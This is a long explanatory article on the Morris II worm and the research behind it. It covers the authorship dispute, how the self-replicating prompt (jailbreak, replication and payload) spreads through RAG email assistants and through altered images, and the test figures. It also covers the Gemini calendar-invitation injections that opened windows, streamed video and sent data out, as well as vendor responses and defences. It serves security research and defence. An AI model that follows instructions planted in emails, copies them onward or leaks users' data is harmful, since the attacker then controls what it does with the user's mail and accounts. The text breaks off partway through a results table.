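# Ben Nassi and the Morris II AI worm

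## Who built Morris II, and what Ben-Gurion University contributed

The security researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the computer worm Morris II in a laboratory and made it public in March 2024. The worm spreads between AI email assistants by making each one copy a malicious prompt into the emails it writes.

Nassi and Bitton both earned all their degrees at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in southern Israel, and at least one news outlet described Nassi as a student there in its report on the worm. The authors instead credit Cornell Tech (Cornell University's graduate campus in New York), the Technion (an institute of technology in Haifa), the software company Intuit and, most recently, Tel Aviv University.

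### The 1988 worm and the name

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself and spreads from one machine to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) adds that a worm also does something harmful with the machines it reaches. This harmful task, such as deleting files or stealing passwords, is called the payload. Some worms need the victim's help to spread. ILOVEYOU, for example, spread in 2000 when people clicked on an email attachment. Others are zero-click, meaning that they need no action by the victim. The paper classes Morris II as zero-click because an email assistant automatically passes incoming mail to its language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini).

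Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released the original Morris worm onto the early internet on 2 November 1988. People guessed at the time that it had disrupted about a tenth of all computers online. A US appeals court later put the cost of removing it at between $200 and $53,000 per installation, and Morris became the first person tried and convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Cohen and colleagues reproduce this history in an appendix, as filler text for an experiment on hiding words in pictures. The 1988 worm carried no payload and did harm only by copying itself, so it fits the common definition of a worm better than the one Cohen and colleagues use for Morris II.

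Cohen, Bitton and Nassi borrowed the Morris name because of the university, not the design. They wrote that students of Cornell had developed both worms, which is imprecise. Cohen was a doctoral student at the Technion who had come to Cornell Tech for a summer internship, Nassi was a postdoctoral researcher there, and Bitton worked at Intuit. The name did not last in the academic literature, where *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) calls the same attack RAGworm.

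### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and RAG

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this with text that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data.

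In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is a user who types something to manipulate the model. The victim of an indirect injection is a user whose assistant fetches and acts on text that an attacker planted in a webpage, document or email. One poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant reads it. Nassi's homepage, *Ben Nassi*, includes a small example, an instruction aimed at any AI tool asked to summarise the page.

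A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its built-in restrictions. Brodt and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection, which puts the attacker's text into the model's input, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Injection alone may be enough if the planted text asks for something the assistant would do anyway, such as forwarding a message. The text version of Morris II uses both injection and a jailbreak.

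Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored documents that resemble a query and giving them to the model as context. When a new message arrives, an email assistant that uses RAG finds the past emails closest to it in content and gives them to the model along with the request for a reply. This makes replies more accurate and personal. It also keeps them current without retraining the model, because the assistant can draw on recent emails.

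The weak point is how documents get into the store. Cohen and colleagues consider assistants with an "active" store, which automatically takes in every email sent or received, so anyone who knows the user's email address can add text to it. Morris II adds an adversarial self-replicating prompt to the store, which makes a model repeat the prompt in its output and also carry out a harmful task.

### Nassi's years at Ben-Gurion

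Nassi studied and worked at Ben-Gurion University, with few breaks, from 2009 to early 2023. *Curriculum Vitae* lists Nassi's bachelor's degree in computer science (2009 to 2013), master's (2013 to 2015) on detecting drunkenness with wearable devices, and doctorate (2016 to 2021) on security and privacy in the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with network connections. Yuval Elovici supervised the master's and the doctorate. Nassi then held a postdoctoral post on the robustness of AI until January 2023.

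Nassi also ran projects at Cyber@BGU, the university's cybersecurity research arm, in partnership with the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Toshiba. The projects began in 2018 with attack scenarios for connected devices, then covered drones and self-driving cars, and in 2022 watermarks for AI models. He had therefore turned to AI before he moved to New York, though he worked mostly on computer vision rather than language models.

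In February 2023 Nassi began a one-year postdoc at Cornell Tech, hosted by Thomas Ristenpart. He then held a research fellowship at the Technion before joining the electrical and computer engineering faculty at Tel Aviv University, where he still works.

Several of the best-known Ben-Gurion projects use light. In *Drones' Cryptanalysis* (2019), Nassi, Elovici, Adi Shamir (the S in the RSA encryption system) and a fourth co-author worked out how to tell whether a drone is filming a particular spot. They make something at that spot flicker, which changes how much video data the drone has to transmit if it is filming there. The pattern shows up in the drone's radio traffic even though the video stays encrypted. *Lamphone*, which Nassi presented in 2020 and published in full in 2022, recovers sound from a room by watching a light bulb. Speech makes the bulb vibrate slightly, and a light sensor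 at a distance can pick up the change. For *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi's team projected images for a split second, and driver-assistance systems, the software that brakes or steers for a driver, detected them as real objects. In conference talks on this work, Nassi named the Tesla Model X and a Mobileye camera unit as targets.

*Lamphone* and the drone work share little with the worm. Both extract information from a signal that a device or room gives off by accident, without feeding the target a command. The phantom attack is much closer. An outsider puts something in front of an AI system's sensor, the system processes it as real, and the car acts on it. The worm appears to exploit a similar weakness, with an inbox in place of the camera. In his Tel Aviv University staff profile, *Dr. Ben Nassi*, Nassi groups the work in the same way, listing the phantom and worm papers under the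 security of AI-powered systems, *Lamphone* under side channels, and the drone work under cyber-physical systems.

Still, the phantom attack did not supply the worm's method. A projected road sign does not copy itself, and knowing how to fool a car's camera would not help anyone write a prompt that a chatbot repeats. The two projects share the researchers' habit of asking what a machine will accept from a stranger. That habit does come from Ben-Gurion, but it is weak grounds for calling the worm a Ben-Gurion invention.

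### Which institutions can claim the worm

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi have released this line of work in several forms, and their affiliations, which normally record where researchers worked when they did the research, are not the same throughout. After the March 2024 preprint, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described in September how jailbreaks can also pull whole documents out of a RAG store. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025) appeared the following year in the proceedings of CCS, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. Its code repository lists the institutions for that version.

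| Version | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, first preprint, March 2024 | Cornell Tech, Technion, Intuit |
| Cohen and colleagues, companion preprint, September 2024 | Technion, Intuit, Cornell Tech |
| Cohen and colleagues, repository for the 2025 conference paper | Technion, Cornell Tech, Tel Aviv University, Intuit |

Most of the changes in affiliation follow Nassi's career. In March 2024 he listed only Cornell Tech as his affiliation, while Cohen listed Cornell Tech and the Technion, and Bitton listed Intuit. By September Nassi had email addresses at the Technion and Cornell. The repository does not match institutions to people, but it presumably includes Tel Aviv University because Nassi had joined the faculty there. Ben-Gurion University appears in none of the three rows.

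The funding supports the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge funding from Cornell Tech's Jacobs Urban Tech Hub and from the Viterbi Fellowship, which the Technion awards to prospective faculty members. Nassi lists matching fellowships among his awards, from 2022 and 2023 respectively. The authors also thank Ristenpart and Michael Escosia for their support in the Technion summer programme that brought Cohen to New York.

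The collaboration with Cohen seems to have started in that programme. Cohen, in *Stav Cohen*, dates the Cornell Tech internship to August to November 2023, and the American Technion Society, in *A New Cyberattack Is Worming Its Way In* (2024), says the research began during it. The society exists to support the Technion, and its article focuses on Cohen without naming the other two authors, but the dates are hard to dispute. Nassi had left Ben-Gurion about seven months before the internship began.

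It is a little less clear who led the work. Cohen is the first author on every released version, and Nassi is the last. In computer science, the first author is usually whoever did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. In his CV from early 2024, though, Nassi lists himself first and gives the paper a different title, *Compromptmized*.

The argument for giving Ben-Gurion some credit rests on two of the three people behind Morris II, Nassi and Bitton, who trained there and formed a research partnership there before the worm. InfoconDB's *Ron Bitton*, a conference speaker's biography, lists a bachelor's degree in software engineering, a master's in cybersecurity and a doctorate, all from Ben-Gurion, and a job as principal research manager at the university's cybersecurity research centre. The Org's *Ron Bitton* lists him as a principal AI security researcher at Intuit.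 He and Nassi had already published two papers together, both with Elovici as a co-author. The first, in 2021, surveyed the security and privacy of commercial drones. The second, in 2023, was about attacking AI models by measuring how long they take to answer. That paper also carries the name of Roei Schuster, whom Nassi, Bitton and Cohen thank for conversations in the worm paper. Cohen, the third person behind Morris II, has a background at the Technion.

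The missing affiliation, the funding and the timing are evidence against that. Some of the public association with Ben-Gurion is also simply mistaken. NewsX's *OpenAI's Chatgpt & Google's Gemini Under A New AI Worm Attack* calls Nassi a PhD student at Ben-Gurion, more than two years after he finished the degree, though it correctly credits the worm to researchers from Cornell, Intuit and the Technion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems* names the same three institutions without mentioning Ben-Gurion.

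Ben-Gurion's name does appear on later research that builds on the worm. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a 2026 paper that treats malicious prompts as a kind of malware, has as its first author Oleg Brodt of the university's Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, where Nassi took his doctorate. Its other authors are Nassi and Elad Feldman of Tel Aviv University and Bruce Schneier of Harvard and the University of Toronto. In *Elad Feldman*, Feldman describes himself as Nassi's doctoral student, and Nassi was already advising him in 2021, during Nassi's years at Ben-Gurion. Nassi's ties to the university also continue on other subjects. In January 2026 Ben-Gurion's research portal recorded Computer News Today's *New Cybersecurity and Privacy Findings from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev Published* (2026), an item on a study of adversarial machine learning in the physical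 world, and linked Nassi and Elovici to it.

Ben-Gurion University trained two of the three researchers who built Morris II, but the worm itself came from Cornell Tech, the Technion and Intuit.

### Was it the first?

Cohen and colleagues call Morris II the first worm designed to target networks of applications that run on generative AI. They also name the earlier work they drew on, including two papers from 2023.

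Eugene Bagdasaryan, Tsung-Yin Hsieh, Nassi and Vitaly Shmatikov developed the technique behind the image version of the worm in an earlier paper. They showed how to alter a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet make an AI model that reads images respond with text the attacker chose. The method adjusts the pixels repeatedly until the model produces that text. Cohen and colleagues extended it to make an email assistant forward the picture to new people, and they say in their acknowledgments that the earlier research inspired some of their ideas. Nassi was at Cornell Tech when the earlier paper appeared in the summer of 2023, so the previous work of his that is technically closest to Morris II also dates from his time there.

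The other paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), bears more directly on the word "first", because Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues had already tried out an injection that spreads by email. They wrote a message addressed to the recipient's digital assistant and gave it to a chat application running OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant issued a command to fetch new mail, followed the instructions in the message and asked for the user's contacts. The researchers simulated the email functions by typing the mail system's responses by hand, and they called the result a simple demonstration.

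About a year before Morris II, this paper described a prompt that travels from one AI assistant to the next by email, and included at least a mock-up of it. Cohen and colleagues undersell the paper when they credit it with an "initial discussion" of the possibility of malware for generative AI. The 2023 mock-up lacked a working email client with a store of real messages, and it didn't measure how often the prompt survived being passed on. Morris II has both the client and the measurements, and its claim to be first holds if it means the first such worm that anyone built and measured.

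## How Morris II spreads, and what the tests measured

Morris II is a piece of text or, in one version, a picture, with no program code of its own. The language model in the victim's email assistant carries out its instructions, and the assistant's ordinary functions for storing, drafting and sending mail pass the worm on to the next person.

### The self-replicating prompt

The text has three working parts. A jailbreak (j) gets the model to obey what follows. A replication instruction (r) makes the model repeat the instructions in its answer. A malicious instruction (m) specifies the harmful action, such as listing private details from the user's other emails. Harmless text can come before and after these parts.

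In the January 2025 revision of their preprint, Cohen and colleagues put this as a formula:

Gⁿ⁻¹(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₁ ‖ suf₁) → preₙ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ pₙ ‖ sufₙ

G is the model, and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The exponent n − 1 is the number of times the text has gone through the model, with each output serving as the next input. The harmless opening (pre), the harmless ending (suf) and whatever the payload produces (p) can differ at each step, but j, r and m must come out unchanged. The instructions therefore stay intact however many assistants handle them, and each assistant adds its own victim's data. In their companion paper of September 2024, Cohen and colleagues call the jailbreak the only challenging part to write, and note that people share jailbreaks openly online.

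In the first preprint, Cohen and colleagues compare self-replicating prompts with SQL injection. They argue that an ordinary prompt works like code that makes a model produce data, such as a summary, while a self-replicating prompt makes the model produce more code, because the next model will treat the output as instructions. In an SQL injection, a database also runs something that arrived as data. The comparison explains how the worm enters a system better than it explains how the worm spreads, because an SQL injection can succeed without producing another one, whereas Morris II stops spreading unless each output is a new attack.

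### Spreading through stored email

The main version relies on RAG. Suppose an attacker sends Alice an email containing instructions for the model, and her assistant stores it. Later, Bob writes to Alice about something else. To answer him, her assistant retrieves the stored emails closest in content to Bob's, including the attacker's, and gives them to the model. The model follows the attacker's instructions, so its reply to Bob also contains a copy of them and private details from Alice's other emails. Bob's assistant stores the reply, and the next person to write to Bob may get the worm too.

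The authors call this passive spread because the poisoned email does not spread until the assistant retrieves it. The revised paper adds another trigger, in which Alice asks her assistant to write a new email to Bob from a subject line or a short draft. Because Alice starts the process and sends the result herself, the term zero-click fits this case only loosely.

In this example, Alice's private details go to Bob. In the revision, Cohen and colleagues say that Morris II does not send the data back to the attacker, whose aim they give as embarrassing users by exposing their information to other users. The prompt affects what the model writes, while the email program determines where the message goes. The first preprint's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, can suggest otherwise because it lists "exfiltrating personal data" among the worm's uses, and in most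 attacks exfiltration means that the attacker receives the data.

That statement fits the later steps better than the first. In the original preprint's version of the attack, the first victim's assistant automatically answers the attacker's email, so any data the payload leaked in that reply would reach the attacker. Anyone who writes to an infected user, including the attacker, might also get a reply containing leaked data. But the worm has no channel for collecting data from everyone it infects.

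### Spreading through a picture

The first preprint also describes a version that needs no RAG. It targets assistants that use a model to choose an action for each incoming email and then carry it out. In the test assistant, the model labeled each message "forward", "spam" or "reply" and picked contacts who might find it interesting. An attacker who controls the label therefore controls the assistant's next action.

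Cohen and colleagues started with a real Cyber Monday advertisement from the drone maker DJI. The model labelled it spam, which stopped it from spreading. They then altered the attached picture, using the pixel-adjusting technique that Nassi and others had published in 2023, until the model labelled the same advertisement "forward". The assistant would then send the email and its picture to the chosen contacts, whose assistants would do the same. Cohen and colleagues call this active spread because the email's arrival is enough to set it off. In this case the model produces only the label, and the email program copies the picture.

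This route assumes full access to the model, because the attacker has to calculate how changing the pixels affects its output. The authors had that access because they ran LLaVA, an openly available model that reads both images and text, on their own server. They defend the assumption by arguing that only a limited number of models are in use and that anyone can download many of them. They also suggest that an image made for one model might work on another, but their spread experiment used only LLaVA, so it gives no evidence about assistants built on closed models such as GPT-4.

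The researchers also tested how much text they could hide in a picture. They tried to embed passages of 1 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in ten photographs of worms. This changed more than 90% of the pixels, but only slightly. The success rate fell as the passages grew longer.

Nassi and his co-authors did not measure how far the image worm spreads, arguing that it is certain to spread once the model outputs "forward". They measured which contacts LLaVA chose in 80 runs with eight real emails. It picked the senders of the first three emails in the list less than 34% of the time and those of the last five more than 50% of the time. This shows how LLaVA handles a list of emails, not whether a second or third assistant would forward the image. The 2025 revision drops the image worm and leaves attacks through images or sound to future work.

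### The first text test

For the text version, the authors built an email assistant and loaded it with 50 real emails from one author's academic account, half of them received and half sent. They treated each of the 25 received emails in turn as new mail and put the poisoned email in the store with the other 49. They repeated this while varying the number of stored emails that the assistant gives the model, using ten sizes from 5 to 50, which makes 250 queries. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

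The worm succeeds only if the assistant retrieves the poisoned email and the model then copies the instructions and leaks some data. A larger context makes retrieval more likely because it includes more of the stored emails, but it also makes copying less reliable. The results for Gemini Pro show this trade-off.

| Emails given as context | Worm retrieved | Instructions copied and data leaked | Authors' estimate of spread |
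|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10 to 20 emails received |
| 20 to 30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2 to 5 |
| 35 to 50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that any one incoming email spreads the worm. If the assistant retrieves the worm 60% of the time and the model then copies it 40% of the time, the chance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or about one in four. The authors' best case for the middle row, one in two, would need the highest retrieval rate and the highest copying rate at the same context size (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). That is unlikely because one rate tends to fall as the other rises.

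GPT-4 also copied the worm every time when it received 5 or 10 emails. Its results for larger contexts are hard to use because the preprint gives different figures for two overlapping ranges. The success rate is listed as 30% to 50% with no errors in the leaked data for 15 to 50 emails, and as 0% to 30% with many errors for 35 to 50 emails. The second set of figures largely matches Gemini's, so it may be a copying mistake.

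The retrieval rate of 100% at the top of the range means little, because the store held only 50 emails and the assistant gave the model all of them.

### The Enron tests

Cohen and colleagues ran a larger test for their September 2024 paper and included it, with the same main figures, in the revised preprint. They used a standard research dataset of staff emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random, gave each a store of 100 emails and added the worm. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash write new emails from a subject line, expand drafts and answer incoming mail, 1,000 times each, for 3,000 runs in total.

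With 20 emails of context, the worm completed every stage in about 20% of runs when the model was answering mail or expanding a draft. It succeeded less often when the assistant had only a subject line to search with. The authors conclude that the worm should reach a new user about once in every five emails that an infected user sends or receives, assuming the other person has a vulnerable assistant and is not already infected.

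The 20% figure also depends heavily on the size of the store. Each run drew on about 100 stored emails, so an assistant that picked 20 of them at random would include the worm a fifth of the time. The worm therefore spread about as often as it would have with random retrieval and perfect copying. In a separate retrieval test, the researchers tried five harmless openings for the poisoned email and let the assistant retrieve 70% of the store. With an opening taken from Wikipedia's article on Enron, the assistant retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time, also close to the 70% expected by chance. With a friendly greeting, it retrieved the worm only 19.5% of the time.

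How often the assistant found the worm also depended heavily on the software that measures how similar two emails are. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the store, it found the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's software and 19.9% of the time with the weakest alternative reported.

In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 20 emails chosen at random would include the worm only once in 500 tries. To be chosen more often, the worm's text would have to resemble the incoming mail much more closely than most stored emails do. However, the worm can be chosen each time new mail arrives until someone removes it from the store, and each infected reply adds another copy to the sender's own store. A large mailbox would therefore probably slow the worm a great deal without stopping it, though the Enron test cannot show by how much.

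A run counted as a successful copy only if the model repeated the instructions word for word, which was a strict standard because a slightly altered version might still have worked. The standard for the payload was lenient, since leaking even one private item counted as a success. When the researchers checked the quality of the leaks, using only email addresses, they found that 26% of the addresses the model listed did not appear in the 10 emails it had received. With 100 emails, the figure was 37%. The model often made up addresses from people's names.

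### How long the worm survives

Another experiment tested whether the instructions stay intact as they pass from assistant to assistant. The authors put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and used each output as the next employee's input. Copying and the payload both succeeded more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop, at every context size from 10 to 100 emails. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the context size.

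In this experiment, the researchers put the poisoned email into the context themselves at every hop. The 90% figure therefore measures how faithfully a model copies a worm it has already received, and is not comparable to the 20% figure. The result still matters because if a model garbles the worm's instructions, that line of infection may end, whereas a worm that an assistant does not retrieve stays in the store and may succeed with a later email.

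Nassi and his co-authors attribute the decline after the 11th hop to randomness in the model's output, but that may not fully explain it. If every hop carried the same risk of failure, a worm that survived 90% of the time at hop 11 would still survive about 83% of the time at hop 20. The measured rates are all lower, so copying seems to get harder at later hops.

The authors repeated the experiment with 10 emails of context and four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was down to 64% by the 20th hop. A model that follows instructions closely may be a better host, but four models from 2024 are too few to establish that.

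### What the conference version changed

In the version published at CCS in 2025, Cohen and colleagues newly report that each infected user's assistant compromises 20 others within one to three days. They add in the accompanying code repository that the time depends on how many emails people send per day. The CCS version also expands the payloads to include promoting content and spreading propaganda.

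The new figure, which counts victims over time, is compatible with the earlier success rate per email. At a 20% success rate, infecting 20 people takes about 100 emails, or 33 to 100 a day, which is plausible for a busy office worker if each success reaches someone new. If every new victim also infected 20 more, the total would pass 400 after two rounds. The real spread would be slower, because colleagues mostly write to the same people.

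### How much the tests prove about real assistants

Nassi and his co-authors built the assistants for the 2024 tests using code from an online tutorial. They say they avoided existing products so as not to release a worm, so the measured rates come from software without a commercial provider's filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the work shows such a worm is feasible but does not demonstrate one spreading uncontrolled through public email systems.

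The conference version partly closes this gap. Its repository lists a full demonstration of the worm on Gemini Workspace, Google's assistant for office email, and another that shows how many stored documents Gemini Workspace and Microsoft's Copilot retrieve. A demonstration on a real product is stronger evidence that the attack can work than more runs on a home-made assistant. But it doesn't give a success rate for that product, and the 20% figure still applies only to the Enron set-up.

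*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents a more automated worm and criticises earlier studies, including Morris II, for covering specific applications and relying on manually written attacks. Both criticisms are fair. Its claim that the earlier worms do not persist between sessions is harder to accept, because Morris II's poisoned email stays in the assistant's store until a later message causes the assistant to retrieve it.

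The text worm is also easy to see, because an infected reply contains a block of odd instructions and a list of private information. A user who reads the draft before sending it could delete both. In the revised paper, Cohen and colleagues say that an attacker could make the instructions invisible on screen, but the leaked data would remain visible.

In the first preprint, Cohen and colleagues accept that human review can stop the worm where an assistant only suggests replies. They argue, correctly, that review is irrelevant to assistants that send mail without asking. They also argue that using people to patch a system's weakness is bad practice because users are unreliable. That is a reasonable principle for designers, but it does not show that users would fail to notice a list of their own contacts' phone numbers at the bottom of a short reply. None of the 2024 experiments put drafts in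 front of real users, so the measured rates apply to assistants that send whatever the model writes, or to users who send drafts without reading them.

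## Who should fix it: Google, OpenAI and the authors

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi reported Morris II to Google and OpenAI before publishing it, although they did not think either company had a bug to fix. In their first replies, the companies largely agreed.

### The first replies

The authors sent their paper to Google's and OpenAI's bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. On 30 January 2024 Google classified the findings as "intended behavior". Cohen and colleagues say that after several more emails Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, asked to meet them about the impact on Gemini and possible mitigations. Google did not comment when Wired covered the worm.

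There is a good case for Google's label. The authors had written their own assistant, which put strangers' emails into the same prompt as the user's request, and Gemini did what the text asked. People often ask models to quote or reformat a passage, so Google could not forbid copying from the input without making Gemini much less useful. The red team's interest does not contradict the label, because a design can work as intended and still be unsafe.

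An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the researchers appeared to have exploited prompt injection "by relying on user input that hasn't been checked or filtered", a statement repeated in TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. The company added that it was making its systems more resilient and that developers should screen the input they pass to the model. The advice to developers is reasonable because only they know which part of a prompt came from a stranger, but it works only if a filter can recognise a malicious email.

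The authors also blame application design. They wrote that Morris II does not result from a bug in the AI services, and have said publicly that Google and OpenAI are not responsible for fixing it. For the revised paper, they also notified LangChain, which supplies software for building applications on language models. However, their first list of countermeasures includes better resistance to jailbreaks, which is partly the model maker's job, and rewording every output so that no instructions survive, which they say either the application or the model's server could do.

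Google, OpenAI and the authors all put most of the burden on whoever builds the application. The authors built the test assistant themselves. But Google also builds the Gemini assistant that reads people's Gmail, and OpenAI builds ChatGPT, which can search a user's inbox, so both companies bear that burden for their own applications.

### Can a model learn to ignore a stranger's instructions?

If training could make a model reliably ignore commands inside an email, the model's maker could solve the problem for every application that uses the model. Otherwise, developers have to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's commands, and limit what it can do when that happens.

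In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to the comparison that Cohen and colleagues had drawn with SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

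He therefore recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would stop Morris II, because an assistant that had just retrieved a stranger's email could not also read the user's other mail or send anything. The rule would also stop the assistant from doing much of its job, which is to answer outsiders using what is in the mailbox.

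Willison (2025) describes the same conflict in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data from an assistant that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An email assistant inherently has all three abilities. A worm needs only the last two, because it can spread spam or propaganda without touching private data.

The case for training models to resist prompt injection rests on what Google and OpenAI report about their own products. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a large set of automatically generated attacks so that it would ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI trained a language model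 to invent attacks, try them on a simulated victim and improve them. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office message, but the agent read a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

Neither company claims that training is enough. In the same post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called a full solution unlikely. Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figures.

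OpenAI has also moved away from its 2024 advice. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that filters placed in front of a model do not usually catch well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It cites an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. OpenAI now recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do little damage. For example, ChatGPT checks whether a link would carry information from the conversation to a third party and, if so, either asks the user or blocks the link.

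The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that OpenAI's comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, when finding a technical fix is the company's job. This criticism has some force against the Atlas post, which advises users to stay logged out where possible and avoid broad requests, but less against the 2026 post, which is mostly about what the system's designer should do.

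On the evidence so far, applications have to assume that the model can be fooled. Training still matters, and it may help more against a worm than against ordinary data theft. A thief who sends a million emails needs only a few to work, but a worm dies out if each infected assistant infects fewer than one other on average. At the conference paper's rate of 20 new victims in one to three days, cutting the success rate per email more than twentyfold would bring that average below one in that time, though the poisoned email would remain in the store.

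### The test on Gemini

In early 2025 Nassi and Cohen turned to Google's Gemini assistants, working with Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach. They attacked Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*). They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference that year.

Most of the attacks began with a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a component that handles only the calendar read the title and passed it to the main model, which plans the work. Google had stopped such components from starting one another and kept each one's input private. But their outputs still went to the main model, so the planted text could get it to start a different component later, when the user sent an ordinary reply such as a thank-you.

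In this way the researchers opened the windows in an apartment, switched on a boiler, deleted calendar events and started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. They also sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server. Attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android. Users can set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders, which would stop many strangers but not a colleague or a former partner.

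Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios but did not run all of them. They took the disinformation scenario from another researcher's demonstration. They extrapolated the worm scenario from their theft of email data. In that scenario, the stolen contacts would go to the attacker's server, and each contact would then receive the same prompt. This would give the attacker a channel for collecting data, which Morris II lacks.

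The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, although its list puts 10 of the 14, or 71%, at those levels. The ratings combine the possible harm with how easy the attack is, on a scale adapted from a car-industry security standard. Nearly every attack scores "very likely" because it needs only a laptop, moderate skill and the victim's email address. These scores show that the attacks were practical, but they aren't evidence that anyone was using them.

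Google received the report on 22 February 2025, asked for 90 days to respond and met the researchers on 6 March. By June it had extended user confirmation to more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for injected instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations and said the defences held, but it published no success rates. In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", though the researchers had filmed them and Google had several teams working to stop them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* presents the defences as layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Nassi and colleagues note that these layers were missing or ineffective when they ran their tests.

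Google's behaviour had clearly changed since January 2024, but the first report concerned a home-made assistant that used Google's model, while the second concerned Google's own assistants. Google may still regard the original finding as intended behaviour, but it now accepts that indirect prompt injection in its own products is a security flaw. Gavish describes a standing process for rewarding such reports, cataloguing them and testing fixes.

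Nassi and colleagues also project that every threat, including the worm, would fall to medium risk or lower if an assistant used five defences they recommend. These include asking the user before acting on outside data, and running each request with and without that data to see whether the result changes. The projection is fragile because it depends on six scores that total 7, for an average of 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any score would raise the average to 1.33 and put the worm back at high risk. The scores also depend on an untested assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors and several months of work.

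### Four defences for email assistants

For Morris II itself, Cohen and colleagues consider four defences and find a problem with each.

| Defence | How it works | Authors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Second model as judge | Another model checks incoming text and outgoing drafts | Slow and expensive at scale |
| Limits on storage | The assistant stores only mail from known senders, or only sent mail and mail the user has answered | Less context, so less useful replies |
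| Length limit | The system flags very long emails | Attackers can write shorter prompts, and many honest emails are long |
| Jailbreak detection | A filter looks for the typical patterns of jailbreaks | Misses new kinds |

A judge is also vulnerable because it is itself a language model and has to read the attacker's text. Limiting storage to known senders would keep out the attacker's first email, but would help less once the worm was spreading, because infected replies come from people the victim already writes to. The first preprint suggests the stricter option of storing no new mail at all. This would stop the worm from spreading through stored email, but the assistant could not draw on recent correspondence.

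### The Virtual Donkey

The authors propose a filter called the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. Because Morris II has to copy itself, the filter checks whether a draft repeats a long passage from one of the emails the model was given. If it does, the draft may be carrying a worm.

The filter compares each draft with every email in the model's context, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. METEOR is similar but allows small variations. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If 150 words of a 200-word poisoned email are the worm's instructions, an infected draft contains those 150 words in order and so repeats at least 75% of the email. An ordinary reply might share only a name, a date and some common words.

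For each measure, the filter keeps the score of the most similar email. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the three scores into a probability, and the user gets a warning if that probability passes a set threshold. The filter needs no extra run of the language model, so it is fast and uses little computation.

Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the filter on 10,000 drafts written from Enron emails, half of them with the worm in the model's context. They then tested it on other payloads, 20 other jailbreaks and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state that the US State Department had released.

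| Test | Worms caught (standard threshold) | False alarms (standard threshold) | False alarms when catching every worm |
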